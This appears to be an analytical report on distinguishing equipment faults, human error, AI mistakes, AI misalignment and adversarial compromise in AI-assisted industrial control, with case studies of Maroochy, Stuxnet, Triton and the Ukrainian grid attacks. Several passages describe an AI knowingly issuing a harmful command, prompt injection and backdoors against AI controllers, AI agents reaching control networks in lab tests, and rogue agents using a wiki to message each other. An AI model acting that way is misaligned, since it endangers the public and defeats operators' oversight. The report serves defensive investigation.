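# Telling accidental misbehavior from adversarial compromise in AI that controls critical infrastructure

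## Safety, security and AI in industrial control

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes such as power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. When one of these processes goes wrong, for example by putting too much chlorine into drinking water, the operator has to work out whether a part failed, a colleague made a mistake or somebody attacked the plant. This is harder if an AI helped run the process, because the AI may have made a mistake, it may have done something it knew its developer or user did not want, or an outsider may have tampered with it.

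Equipment failure, intrusion and a model's own misbehavior need different repairs. Replacing a valve won't stop an intruder who still has a working password, and locking the intruder out won't fix a model that would take the same action tomorrow. Yet in all three cases the operator may first see the same thing, either an odd reading on a screen or a normal one while water quality worsens.

### The control loop

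Most OT consists of control loops. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes their parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the chlorine level in a pipe, and sends the figure to a controller. The controller uses that figure and a target value, called the set point, to compute a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the process on a display, where they can also change set points and adjust the control algorithm.

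This arrangement is a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, established settings govern the output, and in manual mode people do everything. AI needs the most care in a closed loop, since nobody approves each command before it takes effect.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers. Engineers write its instructions on a workstation and load them into its memory. This makes a PLC easy to adapt, but it also lets anyone who gains control of the workstation change how the process runs. In larger plants the loops are nested, so that a supervisory loop supplies the set point for a loop below it. An AI with no direct connection to a valve can therefore still open it by changing a set point higher up.

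Operators see the process mostly through the same devices they are trying to check. If the chlorine sensor drifts low, the display shows a shortage that does not exist, and the controller adds more chlorine. If someone has altered the PLC, the display may show whatever that person chose. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) records that the Stuxnet malware sent operators false readings that made everything seem fine.

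Plants with dangerous processes, typically chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites, also have a safety instrumented system. This is a separate control system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would leave the other working. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two exchange information. This weakens the evidence available to investigators, because a fully separate system also provides a second set of measurements that nobody could have altered through the ordinary controller.

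### Why safety and security grew up apart

In this report, safety means protection against harm from accidents, faults and errors, and security means protection against intentional harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries, instead uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. By those definitions, a hacked valve that floods a street is a security failure with a safety consequence. Defining the terms by cause is more useful here because investigators are trying to find the cause.

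Safety engineers could build their discipline on failure rates because they can measure how often bearings wear out and valves stick. According to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), traditional safety engineering dealt with harsh conditions and human error within known limits, where users make mistakes but do not try to disrupt the system. Even a part that fails regularly is predictable, so engineers can schedule maintenance and keep spares.

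Engineers normally guarantee that a system will work if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) explains that in security, the surroundings include people who are trying to make those assumptions false. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump fails on demand one time in a thousand and that an identical backup fails independently at the same rate. Both will fail together one time in a million. That calculation does not apply to an attacker who can stop both pumps with the same command and who waits for the hottest day of the year to send it. NIST therefore warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

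The safety and security professions also developed different habits. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) contrasts a safety culture that values openness and assumes a benevolent operator with a security culture that treats hiding information as a legitimate control and expects intelligent, fast-changing attackers. The two groups often sit in different parts of a company. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) describes safety engineers as averse to risk and strict about bounding a system's operating environment, whereas security staff weigh risk against benefit and must accept less predictable outcomes.

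Network connections have since brought the disciplines closer together, because a safety function that someone can reach remotely is only as reliable as its security. AI makes the division even harder to maintain, because a misaligned model fits neither tradition well. No part of it has broken and no outsider is involved, yet its failures may have no stable frequency and may change in response to the checks that people run on it.

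### What AI does in power and water systems

As of late 2026, the uses of AI that utilities describe in public are overwhelmingly forecasting, planning, inspection and customer service. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of reporting by the trade publication Utility Dive, gives several examples. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to spot potential equipment problems and to improve inspection and mapping. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone data on vegetation. National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to help free up grid capacity for large customers, and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on forecasting.

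None of these is closed-loop control, in which software operates breakers or valves without a person in between. The closest examples are small, local systems. CISA notes that some modern PLCs run lightweight, pre-trained predictive models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Vendors also build AI into their devices, for instance to predict changes in grid frequency, and CISA expects more capable devices that can modify control. The guidance does not name any utility using these systems.

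In CISA's survey of uses, predictive models typically work in the layers that run the plant, and language models in the business layers above, sometimes on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which take actions through tools over many steps, also appear in the business layers, as aids to workflow. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and that operators should limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. Much of the industry talks the same way. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company expects utilities to embrace AI that adds to what employees can do. EEPower's opinion piece *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* proposes letting AI monitor and recommend at machine speed, but tracing every change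 to the grid back to a human decision or a protocol that humans approved.

AI is nonetheless moving toward use in operations. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes US Energy Department funding for AI tools that would help manage the grid and support operators in real time. An AI's advice can cause harm even if the AI doesn't directly control equipment. An operator who follows a bad forecast may schedule too little generation, and one who has come to rely on the AI may miss whatever it missed.

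Utilities may also struggle to investigate the AI they already have. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks few utilities could piece together an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them after the fact. New York's utility regulator seems to have a similar but more basic concern. In September 2026, it gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations.

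As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a misaligned or compromised AI disrupting a power, water or other infrastructure service. News reports do describe people attacking infrastructure with AI's help. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, Greig (2026) reports an August warning from US agencies about an "active threat" to Siemens PLCs, in which unidentified attackers disguise AI-generated scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. In *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid*, Machine (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a channel for messages among themselves, while human saboteurs damaged Germany's power system using low-tech means.

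AI models have done more in laboratory tests than in the confirmed cases. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated lab, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models built complete attack plans on paper in roughly 90% of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Still, an investigator who finds an intruder in a plant can no longer assume the intruder is a person.

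*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), by the consultancy Gartner, predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The cause it names, misconfiguration, is closer to human error than to misalignment or attack.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it seems. Hemsley and Fisher note that most cyber incidents in industrial control never become public. If Wilden's expert is right about the missing records, a utility could also have had such a case and misclassified it.

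### The competing explanations

Suppose a waterworks uses an AI to set its chlorine dose, and one night the dose doubles. At least six explanations are open.

| Explanation | What happened at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Equipment or software fault | The chlorine sensor drifted low, and the system dosed more to make up a false shortage. |
| Human error | An engineer entered a limit in the wrong unit. |
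| AI mistake | The AI misjudged the incoming water and did not realize that the dose was harmful. |
| AI misalignment | The AI knew that its users would not want this dose and set it anyway. |
| Compromise of the AI | An outsider fed the AI false data, slipped it instructions or altered the model. |
| Intrusion into the systems around the AI | Someone with a stolen password changed the set point, and the AI had no part in it. |

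An AI can issue the same command by mistake or because it is misaligned. The difference lies in what the AI knew, which valve positions don't show. Researchers test for it by changing the model's situation and watching whether its behavior changes. Mistakes can also develop slowly through what CISA calls model drift, in which the plant changes and a model trained on the old conditions gradually becomes less accurate, so there is no single moment when it went wrong.

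An adversary can compromise an AI controller in three ways. The first is to feed it false or manipulated data. *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (Georgia Tech, 2026) reports that several studies from Saman Zonouz's laboratory have shown that such data can trick AI systems for the grid. A model attacked this way may be working exactly as its builders intended, but on false data. The second is prompt injection, in which an outsider places hostile instructions in material the AI reads, such as a maintenance note. The third is to change the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

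Replaying the night's events may not show whether the AI's misbehavior was accidental or the result of an attack. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same input can produce different outputs. An investigator who gives the AI the same readings and gets a sensible dose therefore can't rule it out as the cause.

An incident can also have more than one of these causes. A utility may leave a PLC exposed to the internet through human error, and an intruder may then find it. An AI may raise so many false alarms that a tired operator dismisses a true one. A prompt injection may compromise an agent and make it act against its owner, and the agent may then intrude into the systems around it. An investigator who stops at the first sufficient cause will miss the others.

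Physical sabotage is another possible explanation for an incident. In August 2008, a section of the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline exploded in eastern Turkey. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that hackers had caused the blast, and many histories of cyberattack repeated the story. A German newspaper later used an internal report to cast doubt on four of Bloomberg's claims, and Robert Lee, an industrial security specialist at the SANS Institute, agreed that the cause was not a cyberattack. Hemsley and Fisher keep the explosion in their history partly as a warning about how hard such attributions are. They classify it as a physical attack, which means that people had correctly suspected an attack but named the wrong kind.

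### Base rates and the odds rule

How strongly should an odd reading move an operator toward suspecting an attack? Part of the answer lies in the reading and part in the base rate, meaning how often attacks cause disturbances in general, before anyone looks at the case in hand. Bayes' rule joins the two:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was none. The posterior odds are the odds the operator should assign to an attack after seeing the evidence.

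Suppose that 1 in 100 disturbances at a hypothetical plant is an attack, so the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the evidence, perhaps a command at an unusual hour, is 10 times as likely in an attack as in other disturbances. The posterior odds are then 10 to 99, and the probability of an attack is 10/109, or about 9%.

Of 10,000 disturbances, 100 are attacks. If the unusual command appears in half of the attacks and 5% of the other disturbances, it appears in 50 attacks and 495 other disturbances. A disturbance with that command therefore has about a 9% chance of being an attack, which is lower than most people expect. To raise that probability to 50%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely in an attack as in other disturbances, and to raise it to 90%, 891 times as likely.

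The base rate of attacks matters as much as the evidence in judging whether a disturbance is an attack, and it changes over time. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of cyberattacks on utilities in the summer of 2026. If a campaign like that raised the share of attacks among a plant's disturbances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the same unusual command would mean a 53% chance of an attack. A valve's failure rate would not change with such a campaign. The base rate of AI misalignment is harder to estimate. Without confirmed cases in plants to supply a frequency, any prior has to come from tests on models or from judgment.

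Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent given the cause. With two such signs, each with a ratio of 10, the 9% would become about 50%. Two readings that passed through the same PLC may count as only one piece of evidence, because whoever altered the first could have altered the second.

An attacker who understands this will try to make the attack resemble a fault. The closer the imitation, the closer the ratio falls to 1, because the evidence becomes almost as probable without an attack as with one. At a ratio of 1.2, the chance of an attack in the example is 1.2%, barely above the base rate, however much such data the operator has. To distinguish them more reliably, the operator needs evidence that the attacker could not shape, such as a measurement from an instrument on a separate network or a log stored somewhere else.

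## Maroochy, Stuxnet and Triton: attacks that looked like equipment faults

Three of the best-known attacks on industrial plants produced symptoms that engineers could reasonably attribute to equipment faults. They hit a sewage system in Australia in 2000, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran before 2010, and a refinery in Saudi Arabia in 2017. AI did not control any of these plants. The public knows about these attacks because someone eventually found the intruder or the malware, so they don't show how often an attack is mistaken for a fault and never discovered.

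### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a rural and tourist district about 100 kilometers north of Brisbane, had some 120,000 residents and a newly installed sewer control system in 2000. Abrams and Weiss reconstruct the attack on that system, largely from the court record, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. The contractor Hunter Watertech had put a small computer at each of 142 pumping stations to start and stop the pumps and to send alarms by radio to a central computer.

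In early 2000, pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss date the first faults to February 9, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) puts them in late January. The system had never before logged more than three or four faults a day, and the number rose sharply.

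The utility's staff blamed the new system. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of water and sewage, later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that he and his colleagues first suspected a neighboring control system or badly implemented software. These were sensible guesses, since the system had only just gone into service.

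Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. This counted against a bad installation, since reinstalling should have fixed it. It was weaker evidence against a flaw in the software's design, because the new copy would have had the same flaw. According to Stringfellow, settings at the pumping stations also kept changing in ways that the system could not have caused by itself.

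Nobody could check where the changes came from, because the system kept no record of its radio traffic. In early February, Hunter Watertech began recording every signal on the network. Its investigator, Mr. Yager, traced the messages corrupting the system to what appeared to be pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering.

Yager then changed the station's identification number from 14 to 3, so any later message bearing the number 14 would have to come from somewhere else. On March 16 the system malfunctioned again, and Yager exchanged messages with a sender using the number 14. He blocked it for a while, but then his own computer briefly lost access to the network, and the false messages resumed under the number 1.

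A broken station might well send garbage, but it is hard to think of a fault that would make it keep using an identity after the engineers had taken it away, and then switch to a new one when they blocked the old. Idaho National Laboratory treats March 16 as the day the engineers confirmed that a person was responsible, about five weeks after the first faults by the court's dating, or about seven by the laboratory's.

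The correct diagnosis did not stop the damage. The central computer could no longer control the stations properly, so the council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. On March 26, about 800,000 liters of raw sewage overflowed, ran through more than 500 meters of open drain in a residential area and reached a tidal canal.

Yager and other witnesses thought the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff probably did. Vitek Boden fitted that description because he had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and then asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January.

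By April 23 Boden was under surveillance. That evening, between about 7:30 and 9:00, someone used station 4's identification number to disable the alarms at four pumping stations. Police stopped Boden's car at around 10:00 and found a pumping-station computer set to identify itself as station 4. Its serial number showed that it should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession. They also found a two-way radio tuned to the sewage network's frequencies and a laptop with the contractor's configuration program. Witnesses testified that the program had no practical use except to work with the council's system.

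Boden told police that everything in the car was his, and that he used the laptop for study, letters and the family business. From February 28 on, the laptop's start-up and shutdown times were consistent with the attack times in Yager's log. The two records were made independently, so the match was harder to explain than Boden's possession of the equipment, some of which a former site supervisor might have an innocent reason to own.

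The prosecution could also point out that, according to Abrams and Weiss, the problems associated with the attack stopped when police arrested Boden in April. But Idaho National Laboratory found that the overall level of faults did not return to normal until October, because problems in the system had built up in the meantime. This weakened the evidence, since someone who had only a daily count of faults would not have seen it return to normal in April.

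At trial Boden argued that a malfunction, or a mistake by council employees, could have caused some of the messages. He presented as evidence three sets of identical messages, sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution attributed only the set from 004 to him, and he argued that if the other two had arisen without an attacker, the third might have too. An engineer who had worked on the installation replied that all three came from the configuration program, and that people trying to repair the damage had sent the first two. Yager agreed that maintenance staff were responsible for those two and ruled out a mechanical error. The repair work had therefore left messages in the record that looked much like the attacker's.

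The jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. His appeal succeeded in part, although Abrams and Weiss say that it failed. Queensland Judgments, an online record of the state's court decisions, shows that the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions in May 2002. The others stood, and Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

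### Stuxnet, 2010

The operators at Maroochy could see that something was wrong, but Stuxnet's makers built it to hide its effects from operators. Hemsley and Fisher explain that the malware checked each system it reached for an exact combination of software and equipment, and shut itself down if it did not find a match. When it found one, it altered the instructions in the plant's PLCs and the data that the PLCs sent to the operators' screens.

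Most analysts believe Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed to separate one form of uranium from another. A centrifuge can break because it runs at the wrong speed, has a poor bearing or has a flaw in its metal. The model that Iran mostly used at the time was known for breaking often.

Suppose an engineer finds a broken centrifuge and the record of its speed looks normal. The record suggests that the machine failed while running within its limits, so the engineer has good reason to suspect a bad part. The engineer would have the same reason if someone had falsified the record. A false display therefore hides an attack and also gives the operator evidence for the wrong explanation.

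Hemsley and Fisher note that Stuxnet also hid its changes to the PLC's program from an engineer inspecting it. A separate instrument measuring the machine's sound or vibration could have revealed the speed changing while the screen showed it steady.

As far as the public record shows, nobody made such a comparison at Natanz, and the discovery came from outside the plant. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the malware while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Stuxnet had spread widely by then, including to systems in the United States, so an infection did not prove that the computer's owner was the target.

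Analysts worked out Stuxnet's target from its code. Researchers at the US security company Symantec found that the code acted only where it detected certain makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed, running at frequencies that suited centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, noticed that another part of the code dealt with machines in groups of 164, which was how Iran arranged its centrifuges at Natanz. Few other plants would have matched on both points. The match is strong evidence of what the makers intended, but not of how much damage they did.

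Estimates of the damage vary. Hemsley and Fisher report that some people believe Stuxnet damaged as many as one-fifth of Iran's centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, suggested that it damaged about 1,000, or roughly one in nine of those installed. It based this on international inspectors' counts, which implied that Iran had removed about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. In November 2010, Iran's president said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but he gave no figure.

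The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence for serious damage was circumstantial, and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period. The damage is hard to assess partly because centrifuges at the plant often broke anyway. Some of the 1,000 would have needed replacing without any attack, and the inspectors' count does not separate those from any that Stuxnet damaged.

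Hemsley and Fisher describe what Stuxnet put on the screens at Natanz, but not what the engineers there concluded from it while their machines were failing. The false readings would have encouraged them to blame bad parts, but the conclusion that they did is an inference from the malware's design. Without the engineers' own account, there is no way to know whether they made a wrong diagnosis or how long it lasted.

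### Triton, 2017

The investigators of the Triton attack have described their first diagnosis. The attack targeted Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric.

In June 2017 one of them shut down part of the complex, although everything seemed to be working normally. Accounts differ on the exact date. *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2022) gives June 2, a Friday. Julian Gutmanis, an industrial security specialist who investigated the case later that summer, placed it on a Saturday evening, when most engineers were away, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). E&E News, whose account draws on interviews and non-public documents, also gives the day as Saturday.

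Gutmanis and Schneider disagree about what happened next. In Gutmanis's account, the plant called in Schneider, whose staff collected logs, checked the controller's mechanics, studied the data in their own laboratory and concluded that a mechanical failure had caused the shutdown. Schneider told Dark Reading that its staff were not on site, and that the plant had taken the controller offline, removed the main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. Cutting the power had cleared the processors' memory, so the laboratory could test only whether the parts worked, and it found no fault. E&E News supports Gutmanis's claim that Schneider's staff were at the plant, reporting that its specialists ran tests there before taking the controller away.

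The difference matters because a mechanical failure would have explained the shutdown, while a finding of no fault left it unexplained. If a laboratory finds nothing wrong with a safety controller that stopped a refinery, the obvious next step is to look for a cause outside the controller. On either account, nobody did. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) quotes Gutmanis as saying that the June review covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The plant restarted after about a week, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

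There were other signs that something was wrong. The plant's antivirus software flagged a well-known tool for stealing passwords. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed Gutmanis and another investigator for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*, adds that operators received daily alerts that key switches on the safety controllers had been left in a position that allowed reprogramming. The operators cleared the alerts and ignored them. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs before the August shutdown, 14 of them relatively easy to notice, and estimates that with earlier attention to these, it could have taken less than ten days to understand the attack. The laboratory identified these signs in hindsight, while the operators had to pick those 14 out of all the other alerts that a refinery generates.

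At 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4, the safety controllers shut the plant down again. (Idaho National Laboratory, E&E News and Rhysider give this date; Dark Reading gives August 7.) This time the shutdown involved six controllers, including some that protected the sulfur recovery unit, where a leak could release hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost instantly. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

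Six controllers are very unlikely to wear out in the same minute, but a shared cause such as a bad software update could have stopped them all without any attacker. The logs showed that someone had sent new configurations to the controllers that evening without approval. The plant's staff traced these to a computer in the operations room and found that an unauthorized person had been connected to it remotely.

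Even then, the plant was slow to give up the idea of a fault. The people who first told Gutmanis about the shutdown described mechanical problems and wanted a security analyst on the phone as a precaution. But Schneider says the plant already suspected a cyber incident when it asked the company for help in August. Both accounts may be right if people at the plant held different views.

Gutmanis asked more questions, learned of the odd logins and flew out with a small team a couple of weeks after the shutdown. He first suspected that one of several contractors working at the plant, an operator or a malicious insider had gained access to the engineers' computers, and he told Rhysider that a remote attack was "the last thought on my mind."

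The investigators first compared the program running on the controllers with the engineers' copy and found that some inputs and outputs did not match. Because they knew exactly when the plant had shut down, they could focus on what the engineers' computers had been doing just before. On one of them, the investigator Naser Aldossary noticed a folder named after a printer brand. He asked the engineer beside him whether the plant had any printers of that brand, and it had none. The team found the attack tools on that computer.

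To find out who had put them there, the team checked the logs of the firewall between the plant's office network and its control network. The firewall had recorded both successful and failed connections. Sessions from outside the company were open when files were created on the engineers' computer, which made an insider look much less likely.

This overlap mattered because the network also contained malware that had nothing to do with the shutdown, some of which, Gutmanis said, had been there for years. If the investigators had stopped at the first malicious file, they could have blamed the wrong malware. They copied the attack tools from the engineers' computer. When they later looked at it again, somebody had deleted the tools, which meant that the intruder was still active.

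The correct diagnosis came about two and a half months after the first shutdown. The refinery resumed work on August 14, before the investigators understood what they were dealing with. Idaho National Laboratory dates a full understanding of the malware to November. Identifying the attackers took longer. Investigators saw signs that a group with links to Iran had also probed the refinery's network, and Iran had an obvious motive. In 2018 FireEye, the US security company that Petro Rabigh hired, instead tied the intrusion to a research institute in Moscow. It expressed high confidence in this link but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had developed Triton.

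US prosecutors later charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at that institute. No court had tested their allegations when they announced them in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. They alleged that the conspirators designed the malware to let the refinery run in an unsafe state while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice.

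If that is right, the people who diagnosed a malfunction in June were correct that something had malfunctioned, but it was the malware. The refinery learned of the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. If the malware had worked, there would have been no shutdown to investigate, and the operators would have kept trusting a safety system that no longer protected them.

### Why plant readings could not settle the cause

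At Maroochy, a sensor on an idle pump would have given the same reading whether a relay had failed, a technician had entered the wrong setting or Boden had sent a command. More accurate sensors would not have distinguished these causes, because they would still have recorded only whether the pump was running.

Control systems often keep poor records of security breaches. ENISA's *Can we learn from SCADA security incidents?* (2013), a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that their logs are designed to record disturbances in the process instead. Some components also overwrite their data too quickly for anyone to collect it practically. Maroochy's log began only after the trouble had started, so investigators could never examine the first faults in as much detail as the later ones.

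Repairs can destroy evidence. ENISA warns that people restoring a system may remove or alter traces that an investigator will need. By Schneider's account, this happened in June 2017, when disconnecting the processors from power erased memory that might have shown an intrusion. Someone who believes a part has failed will naturally remove it and send it to the manufacturer, so the first diagnosis contributed to the loss of evidence that might have tested it.

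Investigators settled the cause using evidence of commands and connections that came from outside the industrial process. At Maroochy, they used the radio log and Boden's laptop. At Petro Rabigh, they used the firewall's records and files on the engineers' computer. For Stuxnet, analysts studied copies of the code far from Natanz, where no altered PLC could affect what they saw. They could identify the likely target from those copies, but not why any particular centrifuge had broken.

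The attackers might have been able to tamper with even these records. The intruder at Maroochy was using the radio network that Yager was monitoring. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers had broken into the zone between the office and control networks, whose traffic the firewall logged, and they were deleting files elsewhere. A single log from either site would therefore have been open to doubt. To falsify two separate records consistently, an attacker would have had to alter both and make the times match.

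Inspecting the equipment also helped, but only to rule out a broken part. Yager found nothing wrong with station 14, so he asked who else might be sending messages as that station, and he had an answer within weeks. Schneider's laboratory found nothing wrong with the Triconex processors either, and Schneider returned them to the refinery.

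## The Ukrainian power grid attacks

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, operators at three Ukrainian electricity companies watched attackers take control of their cursors and open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power. The engineers at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh had needed weeks or months to recognize an attack, but these operators could see one happening. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv, this time using malware to issue the switching commands. The grid company took about a month to confirm that attack publicly.

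Accounts of such events often merge three findings that each need their own evidence: that an attack happened, who carried it out, and what the attackers intended. A cursor that moves by itself is good evidence of an attack, but it doesn't identify the attackers or show what they intended. The US government took more than five years to name Russia publicly in its alert on the 2015 attack, and the purpose of the 2016 attack remains uncertain.

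### December 2015

The three companies were regional distributors, which deliver electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Kyivoblenergo served the area around the capital, and the other two served Prykarpattia and Chernivtsi in the west. The attackers opened the first breaker at 3:30 p.m., started on a second company a minute later and reached the third at about 4:00, according to the reconstruction in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017). The companies lost more than 130 megawatts of load, and the outages lasted up to six hours.

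Reports of the damage differ. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a restricted alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, gives the number of affected substations as more than 50. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by specialists from the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, lists 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone, but elsewhere gives a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which the specialists thought was too low. The first estimate of customers affected was only 80,000 because it came from Kyivoblenergo's own notice, before the other two companies' outages were widely known.

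The attackers used stolen passwords and the companies' ordinary remote-access software. ICS-CERT found that this locked operators out of their keyboards and mice at many workstations but left the screens on. Whitehead and colleagues add that the cursors moved as they would if a person were using the mouse, and that staff filmed it.

A fault can freeze a keyboard or trip a breaker, but it is very hard to think of one that would move a cursor across a control screen and select one breaker after another. Nobody had publicly documented a successful cyberattack on an electric utility's control system before, so the base rate was low. Under the odds rule, though, the likelihood ratio in favor of an attack was so high that the low base rate hardly mattered.

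The attackers opened some breakers by sending commands straight to the companies' control servers, without taking over a workstation. An operator who saw only those breakers open would have had more reason to suspect a software fault.

Even the companies under attack did not recognize every part of it. Automated calls from foreign numbers flooded the call centers at Kyivoblenergo and the Prykarpattia company, and Whitehead and colleagues note that Kyivoblenergo logged this as a technical failure. A jammed telephone system is a fairly ordinary fault on its own, but it looked like part of the attack once people knew what had happened in the control room that afternoon.

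Specialists far from the control rooms were also slower to accept that there had been an attack. The SANS team privately doubted the Ukrainian government's claim at first because, in its experience, industrial companies often had reliability problems and wrongly blamed them on unrelated malware. E-ISAC and SANS record that malware samples, interviews with operators and confirmation from several companies persuaded the team to give the claim its highest credibility rating.

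That early doubt was reasonable because the SANS specialists had only a government's statement about a country at war, and ordinary faults were a more common cause of outages than attacks. US officials later reached the same conclusion as the operators, but they relied mostly on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations and could not independently review the technical evidence.

### Restoring power by hand

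The operators knew they were under attack but could not stop it. According to Whitehead and colleagues, at 4:10 p.m. staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to another. The staff then shut down the whole control system and finally the remote connection. One of the three companies cut off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation.

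All the companies eventually took their control systems offline and sent technicians to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. Remote control would have been difficult to restore anyway, because the attackers had changed passwords, wiped computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations. The manufacturers could not repair those devices, so the companies had to replace them. In March 2016, more than two months after customers had their power back, ICS-CERT reported that the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

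None of the companies had planned for a control system that worked against them. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the companies' experience running the network manually, and warns that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation. Staff who rarely operate breakers because software or an AI does it might take much longer to restore power.

Manual operation can also begin before anyone knows the cause. Taking a control system offline and sending someone to the substation works against an intruder, and it may work just as well if the software has crashed. But it doesn't preserve evidence, and the companies still had to find out how the attackers got in before they could trust their networks again.

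### What investigators had to work out afterwards

E-ISAC and SANS concluded that people had caused the outage directly, by operating the control systems. Many news reports blamed BlackEnergy, malware that investigators found at all three companies. It had arrived in emails with infected attachments, the earliest in March 2015. But neither BlackEnergy nor the program the attackers used to wipe computers could open a breaker. BlackEnergy had also infected many other Ukrainian organizations that had no outage, so its presence at a company was weak evidence that it had caused the outage there.

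The two groups of investigators disagreed about how much BlackEnergy had contributed. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers had used it to gain initial access and steal passwords. ICS-CERT considered a connection probable but unproven, since any similar malware could have served the same purpose, and it did not know how the attackers had obtained the passwords. The difference matters because a company that removed BlackEnergy but did nothing else might have left the intruders with working passwords.

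The attackers had entered long before December. Ukraine's deputy energy minister said there was evidence they had been collecting information for at least six months. According to ICS-CERT, they had in one case created new accounts for themselves, and anyone monitoring account changes could have noticed weeks before the outage. Investigators had no recordings of network traffic during the attack and no logs from the field equipment, and the wiping program had deleted some of the other logs.

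It was also unclear why the attackers disrupted operations at these three distributors but not at three other organizations they had broken into. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that the distributors' highly automated networks made them attractive, because an intruder could open breakers at many substations remotely, but they leave the question open.

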